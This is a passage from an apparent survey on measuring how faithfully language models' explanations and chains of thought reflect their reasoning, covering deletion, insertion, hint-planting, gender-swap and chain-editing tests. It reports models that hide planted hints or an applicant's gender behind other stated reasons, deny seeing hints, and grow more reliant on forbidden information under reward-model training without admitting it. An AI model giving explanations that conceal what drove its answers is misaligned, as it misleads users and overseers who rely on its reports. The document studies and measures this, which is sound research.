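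The result means that a correct explanation is some evidence that the network used the premise when it wrote the explanation. The best network in the e-SNLI paper, which had access to both sentences, wrote a correct explanation and chose the right label for roughly 52 of 100 pairs, about 7.7 times as many as the network without the premise. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a network used the premise, then by Bayes' rule one correct explanation should raise that estimate to about 88%.

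That estimate applies to the part of the network that wrote the explanation, and it applies to the label only if the label had to depend on the same information. In systems A and B, the writer always has the premise, so the chance of a correct explanation is 90% for both. The ratio of those chances is 1, so the observer's estimate of whether the classifier used the premise stays at 50%.

The e-SNLI network that chose its label first has the same gap. It turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v, and combines them into one list of features:

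- f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. Both the classifier and the explanation writer receive f, and the writer also receives the chosen label. Nothing in this design forces the classifier to give any weight to the features that involve u. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

- L = α L(label) + (1 − α) L(explanation), with α = 0.6

Any feature that predicts the label, including a shortcut, reduces the first term. Reducing the second term usually requires the premise. The network can therefore use a shortcut for the first and the premise for the second. Its accuracy of 84% is well above the 67% available from the hypothesis alone, so the classifier must have used the premise for some pairs. However, an explanation does not show whether the classifier used the premise for the pair it explains. The same architecture also reached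 84% without an explanation writer, so the accuracy figures give no sign that learning to explain changed how the network chose labels.

The defence works better for Camburu and colleagues' other two networks, which predict the label from the explanation alone and are about two points less accurate. If one of them writes a correct explanation, it very probably used the premise. Even so, the part that writes the explanation could first have reached the label by a shortcut, like the selector in the film review about Iran.

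The experiment might well have much the same result today, because even a far stronger model cannot describe a premise it hasn't seen. But the models that people use have the whole input, and they can write an acceptable justification for most correct labels whether or not they needed it to find the label. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the same gap between the written reasoning and the actual process in chains of thought. In 2018, a correct explanation was at least a sign of an unusually good network, but most models can now write one, so it is much weaker evidence about the source of an answer.

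### Do plausibility and faithfulness rise together?

The score could still be useful in practice if models that write more plausible explanations also tend to write more faithful ones. The diagram from Jin and colleagues does not rule this out, although they conclude from it that plausibility cannot indicate how transparent a model is. Two quantities can be independent when a third is fixed but correlated when it varies. Among children of the same age, height may reveal little about vocabulary, but across all ages, taller children tend to know more words. Plausibility and faithfulness could likewise both increase as models improve, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

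Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, looked for such a link in six versions of Gemma 2, a family of open language models. They used three sizes, each with and without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. To measure faithfulness, they used activation patching, which finds the internal states that matter to an output:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its internal states.
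2. Change a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again. The probability of the original output usually falls.
3. Repeat the second run with one saved state put back in place, and record how much of the probability returns.

Doing this for every word position and layer gives a table of causal effects. Yeo and colleagues made one table for the answer, Cₐ, and one for the explanation, Cₑ. They measured the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is high when the same states matter to both the answer and the explanation.

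GPT-4o graded the plausibility of each explanation on six questions, with the reference explanations in view. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on e-SNLI, and more strongly on ComVE, a test of whether a statement goes against common sense. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

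The models also differed in general ability, which could explain the link by itself. On e-SNLI, the smallest model without chatbot training had 59% accuracy and a faithfulness score of 0.08, while the mid-sized chatbot had 90% and 0.41. Another measure in the same study, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, ranked some of the models in the opposite order. On that measure, the smallest model scored 0.65 and the largest chatbot 0.54. So whether the two properties rise together depends partly on which measure of faithfulness researchers choose.

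Activation patching also does not take into account what the explanation claims. In one e-SNLI item, two girls hang tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether they are in a room with red curtains. One of the models correctly answered "no", but explained that the sentence was about the girls and the tree and did not give the colour of the curtains. The sentence does give the colour, yet the explanation scored 0.74 because the same internal states mattered to the answer and to the explanation.

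A second comparison gives the defence less support. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four language models to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether news articles contained signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to list the words that supported its answer. They compared these words with the words people had highlighted and with the results of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a model's output back through the network to the input words.

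On the English reviews, three of the models agreed moderately well with people about which words mattered, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60. The fourth reached 0.32 to 0.35. On the forced labour task, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign in question. The words LRP picked out matched the human highlights little or not at all on either task.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The models' own lists, the human highlights and the LRP words did about equally well overall. Brandl and Eberle conclude that these self-explanations are good explanations for text classification because they are closer to human highlights than LRP is and no less faithful.

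A large difference in plausibility came with no consistent difference in faithfulness. The annotators who made the human highlights had no access to the models. If their choices did as well on the faithfulness test as a model's own list, the test probably picked up which words matter to the task, such as "dull" in a negative review. It is reassuring that the models respond to such words, but a list could pass without reporting anything inside the model. The study also left out explanations of wrong answers, where human reasons and the model's reasons are most likely to differ.

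Explanations do carry some information about the models that write them. Mayne and colleagues found that reading a model's explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the errors that observers made when predicting its other answers. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not reliably more faithful. Earlier studies they cite found positive, mixed and negative relationships between model size and faithfulness. Ability and faithfulness may therefore rise together among weak models but not among the strong ones that people now use.

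Even a firm correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across models would not justify trusting a single explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a weak model's explanations are plausible and 40% are faithful, while the figures for a strong model are 90% and 80%. Both rates are higher for the strong model, but if plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated within each model, 80% of the strong model's plausible explanations are faithful, and so are 80% of its implausible ones. Of every 100 explanations from the strong model, 18 would then be plausible but unfaithful, and the score would not distinguish them from the plausible ones that are faithful. The weak model would produce 36, so the correlation would still be a reason to choose the strong model.

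### What training on the score selects for

The problem gets worse when developers also train the model to score well. Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that training a text generator on human explanations does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, analyses a closely related problem in more detail.

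In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a sequence of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

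- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

As long as people judge the training scenarios correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data give no basis for favouring one over the other. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator matches the data better because it copies those mistakes.

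Christiano and colleagues' argument concerns facts about the world, but it also applies to explanations of a model's answers. Here the direct translator would report what drove the answer, and the human simulator would write what an annotator would have written. The two agree only when the model reached its answer the way the annotator would have. When the model used a shortcut, the reference still contains the annotator's reason, so the simulator scores higher. On the 100 pairs in the invented example, the simulator scores 90 for system B and the direct translator scores close to zero. This can happen even when every reference is correct about the sentences.

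It is hard to fix this by adding a requirement to the training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state, because a pure human simulator would ignore those changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among answers a person might believe. Its answers vary with the state but don't describe it. An explanation writer could pass the same kind of test by using the model's internal state to choose which of several good reasons to give.

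Training towards human explanations can still have good effects. Jin and colleagues distinguish three cases by which part of the system can change. If the method of producing explanations is fixed, as with a heatmap computed from the model's own weights, the explanations can only become more human-like if the model relies more on the features people use, which may also improve its answers. If the model is fixed and developers select or train only the explanation method, the model makes the same mistakes but gives more convincing reasons for them. If both can change, the effect may be a mixture. Free-text explanations usually belong to this last case, because training can change how a model writes without changing how it answers.

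Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility is the wrong objective, and part of their argument concerns people who work with an AI system. Let a person alone be right with probability h and the AI with probability m. Suppose the person accepts the AI's answer with probability p, depending on how plausible its explanation is, and otherwise decides alone. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, their joint accuracy is

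- p × m + (1 − p) × h

This is a weighted average of m and h, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A doctor who is right 80% of the time, with an AI that is right 90% of the time and an acceptance rate of 70%, would reach 87%. The doctor would do better to accept every AI answer, and the explanations would add nothing. The doctor and the AI together can beat either one alone only if the explanations are more plausible when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

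Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods of producing heatmaps for a classifier of brain tumours. Methods with higher average plausibility also gave more misleading explanations, meaning highly plausible explanations of answers that were probably wrong. This is partly true by definition, because a method that makes all explanations more plausible also makes explanations of wrong answers more plausible. The methods also differed in how faithful they were, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the pattern holds among faithful methods alone. The evidence is strong enough to reject plausibility as the only target, but it does not rule out using plausibility for a narrower purpose, such as helping people spot wrong answers, provided someone has checked that it does so.

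A grader who sees only the text of an explanation can miss what the model relied on. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small Llama model maths problems with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. To measure how much the model relied on the solutions, they replaced each one with the solution to an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

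Ferreira and colleagues then used a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to each problem. A reward model is a network trained to score responses as people would, and this one was given the prompt and the response but no reference explanation. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of that gain was real, because the accuracy gap between having the solution and not having it shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. In a second task, the model had to choose a pronoun for a person in a given job without relying on stereotypes. Using the reward model to select answers raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share that acknowledged the job's influence rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. When they trained the model on the reward model's preferences, the trained model's reliance on the forbidden information grew in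 seven of eight comparisons, without a matching rise in admissions.

A grader with more of the context may not make full use of it either. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Removing the question from the input changed the scores relatively little. When one of these reward models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Altering the numbers in the question changed the scores more, so the reward models were sensitive to mismatches between question and solution. But the scores depended mostly on whether a solution was complete and internally consistent, and a made-up explanation can be both.

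As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues ran each problem again without the forbidden information and gave the reward model the result, which the response does not contain. They did this so that the reward model could detect when the answer had depended on the forbidden information. It reduced the number of misleading explanations in both tasks.

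## Tests that change the input or the stated reasoning

For their reward model, Ferreira and colleagues added a run without the forbidden information, which is a simple intervention test. Other tests insert words, plant hints, alter facts about the case or edit the model's own reasoning. The tests catch different kinds of unfaithful explanation, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows how it was produced.

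### Deleting the highlighted words

Highlights are the easiest explanations to test, because a tester can delete the highlighted words and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each answer, among them e-SNLI and a set of film reviews. Their benchmark scores a model's highlights by agreement with the human ones, which is a reference-matching score, and also by two intervention tests. Let m(x) be the probability of the answer that the model originally chose, given the input x, and let r be the highlighted words:

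- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model relied on the highlighted words, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the stick pair and highlights "stick" and "empty-handed". If the probability drops to 0.40 without these words and is 0.90 with only these words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Neither score has a fixed pass mark, so researchers compare the scores of different methods with one another and with the scores for randomly chosen words.

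Many methods give every word a weight instead of choosing a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-weighted 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They compared three methods on the same classifier. Attention uses weights from inside the network, gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. In the table, agreement is higher when a method ranks human-highlighted words above other words.

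| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
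| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention agreed most with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. LIME agreed with people hardly better than a random ordering did, yet it had the highest comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the words it picked lowered the model's confidence the most. On e-SNLI, LIME was best on all three measures, so agreement and comprehensiveness can also favor the same method. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it finds important words by altering the input and observing how the output changes, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

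Deletion tests can miss a word the model used if other words support the same prediction. Suppose the premise says that the adult holds a stick and carries a bag. After "stick" is deleted, the bag still contradicts "empty-handed", so the probability may hardly change even if the model had used "stick". A highlight on "stick" would then get a comprehensiveness score near zero.

Deletion can also mislead in the other direction. "An adult dressed in black holds a" is not a sentence, and a model may lose confidence just because the text looks odd. Sun lists this shift away from normal inputs as a weakness of deletion tests, along with the loss of useful context. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, removing random words lowered the average probability by 0.058 on film reviews and 0.081 on e-SNLI (the random rows in the table).

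DeYoung and colleagues did not run the intervention tests on models that first select some words and then answer from those alone. They considered such models faithful by construction and reported only the models' agreement with people. This can miss cases like Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film review about Iran, where the selector had already chosen the answer using a word it did not pass on.

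A free-text explanation is harder to test by deletion because its sentences are not part of the input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis by Ambsdorf (2022), adapted both deletion scores to models that explain answers about images, using estimates of how relevant each part of the input is. To check his measures, Ambsdorf removed inputs that let a model's explanation generator work independently of the part that chose the answer, which ought to make the model more faithful. A third measure, which compares the inputs that matter to the answer with those that matter to the explanation, rose as expected for the text in the image version of e-SNLI. It did not rise for the images, or for either text or images in a second dataset, and the adapted deletion scores did not always change with it.

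### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Insertion suits free text better. If a new word changes the model's answer, the tester knows one thing that mattered and can look for it in the explanation. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Insert a word or short phrase somewhere in the input.
2. Keep the case if the model's answer changes.
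3. Read the new explanation. If it mentions none of the inserted words, count it as unfaithful.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the testers added "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is right because the suit is black. But its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

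To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a network to suggest insertions and tried four suggestions at each of four positions. Across four models, the insertions changed the label for 50–60% of the e-SNLI test pairs. The explanation did not mention the insertion in 41–53% of those cases, or 23–27% of all test pairs. When the researchers also tried random adjectives and adverbs, the share of all pairs rose to 31–37%.

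These totals depend on how hard the testers search, because trying more positions and more candidate words would find more failures in the same model. A total of 37% means that the search found a failure for 37% of the pairs, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. Two models are comparable only if the testers searched equally hard on both.

The test also assumes that the model changed its answer because of the new word itself. An insertion could instead shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence, which the explanation might correctly name. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check it. They did check 800 cases for paraphrases of the inserted word, which an exact-word search would miss, and found none. But their models were small networks trained on these datasets, and a modern language model is more likely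 to write "navy" when the tester inserted "blue".

The four models differed in whether one network or two produced the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation came before or after the label. No arrangement was consistently more faithful than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that writing the explanation first makes it reflect the causes of the label more accurately. The comparison does not test Camburu and colleagues' stricter design, because the part of each model that chose the label always received the original input, not only the explanation.

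The second test from Atanasova and colleagues, input reconstruction, is closer to a test of sufficiency. It turns the explanation into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Most e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so a program can use X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis. In one original pair, the premise is that people are talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral" and explained that talking does not mean having a chat. But when given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so the stated reason alone did not lead it to "neutral".

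The program could rebuild an input for only 39–45% of the e-SNLI pairs, because X and Y had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. In the results table, failures make up 7.7–9.7% of all pairs, or about 17–24% of those the program could rebuild. A failure may come from missing context rather than a fault in the model's reason, because the new pair is much shorter than the original.

### Why copying the input passes, and how to repair the test

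A model with no information about its own reasons can get a perfect result on the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which then always contains the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out this loophole in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and argued that a faithful explanation has to mention influential words more often than words that made no difference.

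They also objected to counting only changes of label. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can flip the label, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger. They therefore measured the size of the change with the total variation distance. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each label y before and after the insertion, then

- TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

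In one of their e-SNLI examples, the premise is that four horses pull a carriage, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise gave a TVD of 0.7. This would happen, for instance, if the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction went from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The three changes add up to 1.40, and the TVD is half of that.

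Siegel and colleagues' score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), is the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. It can be written as

- CCT = (T₁ − T₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where T₁ is the average TVD of the insertions that explanations mention, T₀ is the average for the ones they leave out, s is the standard deviation of all the TVDs, and p is the share of insertions that explanations mention. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means that a mention carries no information about influence.

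The table shows three invented explanation writers and four insertions into the sentence about the horses. The numbers are also invented, except the 0.7 for "joyous". Only "plump" and "joyous" change the label.

| Inserted word | TVD | Selective writer | Erratic writer | Copying writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plump | 0.9 | mentions | mentions | mentions |
| joyous | 0.7 | mentions | omits | mentions |
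| brown | 0.1 | omits | mentions | mentions |
| tethered | 0.1 | omits | omits | mentions |
| Failures on the insertion test | | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| CCT | | 0.98 | 0.14 | none |

For the selective writer, T₁ is 0.8 and T₀ is 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.357 and p is one half, so the CCT is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.357 × 0.5, or 0.98. The copying writer does equally well on the insertion test but has no CCT, because a correlation can't be computed without variation in what the explanations mention.

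The loophole matters in practice. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models that had seen 20 example explanations from each dataset. With the largest model and explanations written after the answer, the two tests gave these results:

| Dataset | Explanations that omit an insertion that changed the label | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
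| ComVE (spotting nonsense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations ranked as the most faithful on the original test and the least faithful on the CCT. They scored low on the CCT because they were long and repeated much of the question, whether or not it mattered. The model had learnt this from the examples, since people who write ECQA explanations also have to refute the wrong options. The style of the reference explanations can therefore affect an intervention score too, if the model has learnt to imitate them.

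The CCT still only checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues' model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". The reasoning is poor, since a happy horse can be thin, but the word did change the answer and the explanation mentions it. The mention would count equally if the model had written that the horses' mood was irrelevant. The test also inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, so it doesn't measure a model's reliance on, say, a name or a number.

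### Planting a hint

Inserting a random adjective is a weak test of whether a model's explanation discloses an embarrassing reason. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added features to the input that pushed models towards a particular answer. According to the summary in Young (2026), *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, these features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning rarely mentioned them.

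In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Their hints included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint in the question to answer but denied seeing one.

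The score is a fraction:

- Acknowledgement rate = (answers that move to the hinted option, with reasoning that credits the hint) / (all answers that move to the hinted option)

The denominator should contain only answers that the hint changed, which is hard to arrange. On a question with four options, a model that drops its first answer and switches to another at random will choose the hinted one a third of the time. The test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint didn't affect the answer. Current versions of the test reduce this problem. For example, *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and gives only wrong hints. A model that then gives the hinted answer has probably taken it from the hint.

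The numerator is just as much of a problem, because it depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with five types of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. He graded these cases in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found only 69.7%.

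The gap depended heavily on the hint:

| Type of hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

In its chain of thought, a model might note that a professor favours option B, work through the question, and settle on B for apparently independent reasons. It has then mentioned the hint without saying that the hint affected its answer. Sonnet's stricter criterion is closer to faithfulness, because the hint changed the answer and the model denies or hides this. But a bare mention is still somewhat useful for oversight, because it alerts the reader to the hint.

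Young concludes that acknowledgement rates from studies with different graders are not comparable. For DeepSeek-R1, his graders gave 94.8% and 74.8%, far above the 39% in the Anthropic study, although the prompts and model versions also differed. Changing the grader can also change the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel but seventh with Sonnet. The largest differences between models appeared with all three graders. Seed-1.6-Flash was always last, at 27–40%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was always first or second, at 90–98%.

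Zaman and Srivastava doubt that failing to mention a hint shows that a chain of thought is unfaithful. When they allowed models more reasoning, the models mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They call such chains incomplete, because a network computes many things in parallel and any step-by-step account has to leave some of them out. This argument is weaker for a test like the one in *CRoS*, where the hint turned a right answer into a wrong one, because a chain that omits the hint leaves out the factor that changed the answer.

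The hint test also works only on models that follow hints. If a model nearly always ignores them, few cases remain to score, and a low or high rate may be due to chance. Developers can then learn little from the rate about how the model would describe other influences.

Public evidence about the most capable models comes mainly from the companies that build them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful thinking in its Claude models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its reasoning is less faithful than a previous model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not regularly report faithfulness in its safety reports. The companies use different evaluations,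 so readers cannot tell which company's models are the most faithful.

### Changing a fact about the case

A planted hint tests whether a model's explanation mentions an influence that the tester added. An overseer often cares more about influences that are already in the input, such as an applicant's gender. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of runs and age in 62%, but never gender.

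The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender had played no part, the model should still have preferred the 26-year-old. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender. In one, the model cited her greater life and work experience, which the older applicant also had when described as a man.

Matton and colleagues generalise this to every "concept" in a question, such as age, gender or skills. The causal effect of a concept is the average change in the model's answers when its value changes:

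- CE = average over alternative values of Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y))

P and P′ are the probabilities of each answer y before and after the change, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. For the gender swap, the divergence is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second quantity, EE, is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, averaged over the original and changed questions. EE is zero for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across all its concepts.

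A second language model lists the concepts, writes the changed questions and decides which concepts each explanation cites. Running every version many times would take a lot of computation, so the researchers use a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset. If gender matters a lot in some hiring questions, the estimate for a new hiring question starts from the assumption that gender matters there too.

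These results are more useful than a single rate because they show which influences the explanations hide. On questions about social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of both social bias and safety measures. On medical questions, models misreported which evidence had affected their answers. A manager who learns that a model hides the effect of gender can stop using it to compare men with women. A manager who saw only a low overall score would not know to do this.

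The method shares some problems with simpler tests. It changes one concept at a time, so, like deletion, it can miss redundant evidence. It also assumes that a tester can change one concept without changing others. That is doubtful for age, because readers infer experience from it, as the model did in its own explanation. And like the CCT, it compares how often explanations cite something with how much it matters, without checking whether the explanations describe its effect correctly.

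### Editing the stated reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, the tester can leave the question alone and change the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four such edits on a language model with 175 billion parameters:

- **Truncation.** Cut the chain after each sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is already the same early on, the rest of the chain was probably unnecessary.
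- **Inserted mistakes.** Put an error into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring what it wrote.
- **Filler.** Replace the chain with rows of dots. If accuracy improves over giving no chain at all, the model is using the extra computing time for work that the text doesn't show.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the chain. If accuracy falls although the meaning is the same, the exact wording may carry hidden information.

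In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied these to get the correct answer, 7.2%. The testers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning. The model continued from there and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, so it picked 4.67%. The question still said 24%, so the model's answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

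Reliance on the chain varied widely. Each of the two reliance scores below is an average over all positions of the cut or mistake. A higher score means the answer changed more often.

| Task | Reliance, by truncation | Reliance, by mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
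| Choosing the end of a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer the science questions correctly without the chain, which changed less than 10% of its answers there, compared with more than 60% on the algebra problems. A model can also rely on a chain that doesn't help. On the logic exam, the chain often changed the answer but added only one point of accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. Replacing the chain with filler did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing it made little difference, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign that this model was doing extra computation not shown in the chain or encoding information in its wording.

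Those findings may not hold for current models. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded", so truncating its chain of thought would probably change fewer of its answers, at least on those tasks.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. A strong model may detect the planted mistake and correct it, which shows that it read the chain. Or it may have used the chain in the original run but reached the same answer another way once the chain was removed. Redundant evidence causes the same problem, since the chain and the model's internal computation can each be enough to produce the answer. Lanham and colleagues present each edit as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and do not treat a pass as proof that the chain is faithful.

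### Reporting a cause and being one

Changing the input tests whether the explanation reports what influenced the answer, while changing the stated reasoning tests whether that text itself influenced the answer. Siegel and colleagues call the first property explanatory faithfulness, and they reserve "causal faithfulness" for cases where the answer must also depend on the text.

An explanation can be accurate without affecting the answer, as when a model writes it after answering. On e-SNLI, the largest Llama 2 model had a CCT of 0.411 when it explained afterwards and 0.304 when it explained first. On ComVE, explaining first gave the higher score, 0.238 compared with 0.172. Writing the explanation first gives it a chance to affect the answer, but does not reliably make it more accurate.

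The reverse also happens. Suppose a hint favours option B, and the model argues for B in its chain without mentioning the hint. If the tester cuts the chain short, the model may go back to its original answer, so the chain passes as a cause but still fails the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that unmentioned hints change the answer through the chain. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the model leaves the hint out because each statement in a chain usually helps it reach an answer, and mentioning the hint often wouldn't.

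The distinction may also account for an apparent conflict over model size. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, while Siegel and colleagues got their best scores on e-SNLI and ComVE from the largest model they tested. A larger model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning has less effect on its answers. It may also be better at describing which parts of an input matter. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

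Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers publish results from several tests: hints to catch reasons that a model makes up after settling on an answer, edits to the chain of thought to catch text that the answer doesn't depend on, and paraphrases to catch hidden codes. No leading developer reports all of these. Sun's experiments give another reason to use more than one test. She trained models to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures.

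## Checking the tests on models whose reasons are known

If the tests in the last section all measured faithfulness, a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran many of these tests on the same models and got widely different results. In their view, none of the tests measures faithfulness.

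### Comparing outputs with outputs

A faithful explanation matches a process inside the model, but most tests don't examine that process. The tester changes some text, reads what the model writes next, and checks whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency, and argue that it is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers with one set of parameters and its explanations with another, and the two might agree only because the model learned in training to imitate people's answers and reasons.

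Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the N words of the input, and v(S) is the probability of the model's output when it sees only the words in the set S. The value of word j is the average difference it makes when it joins a set of other words:

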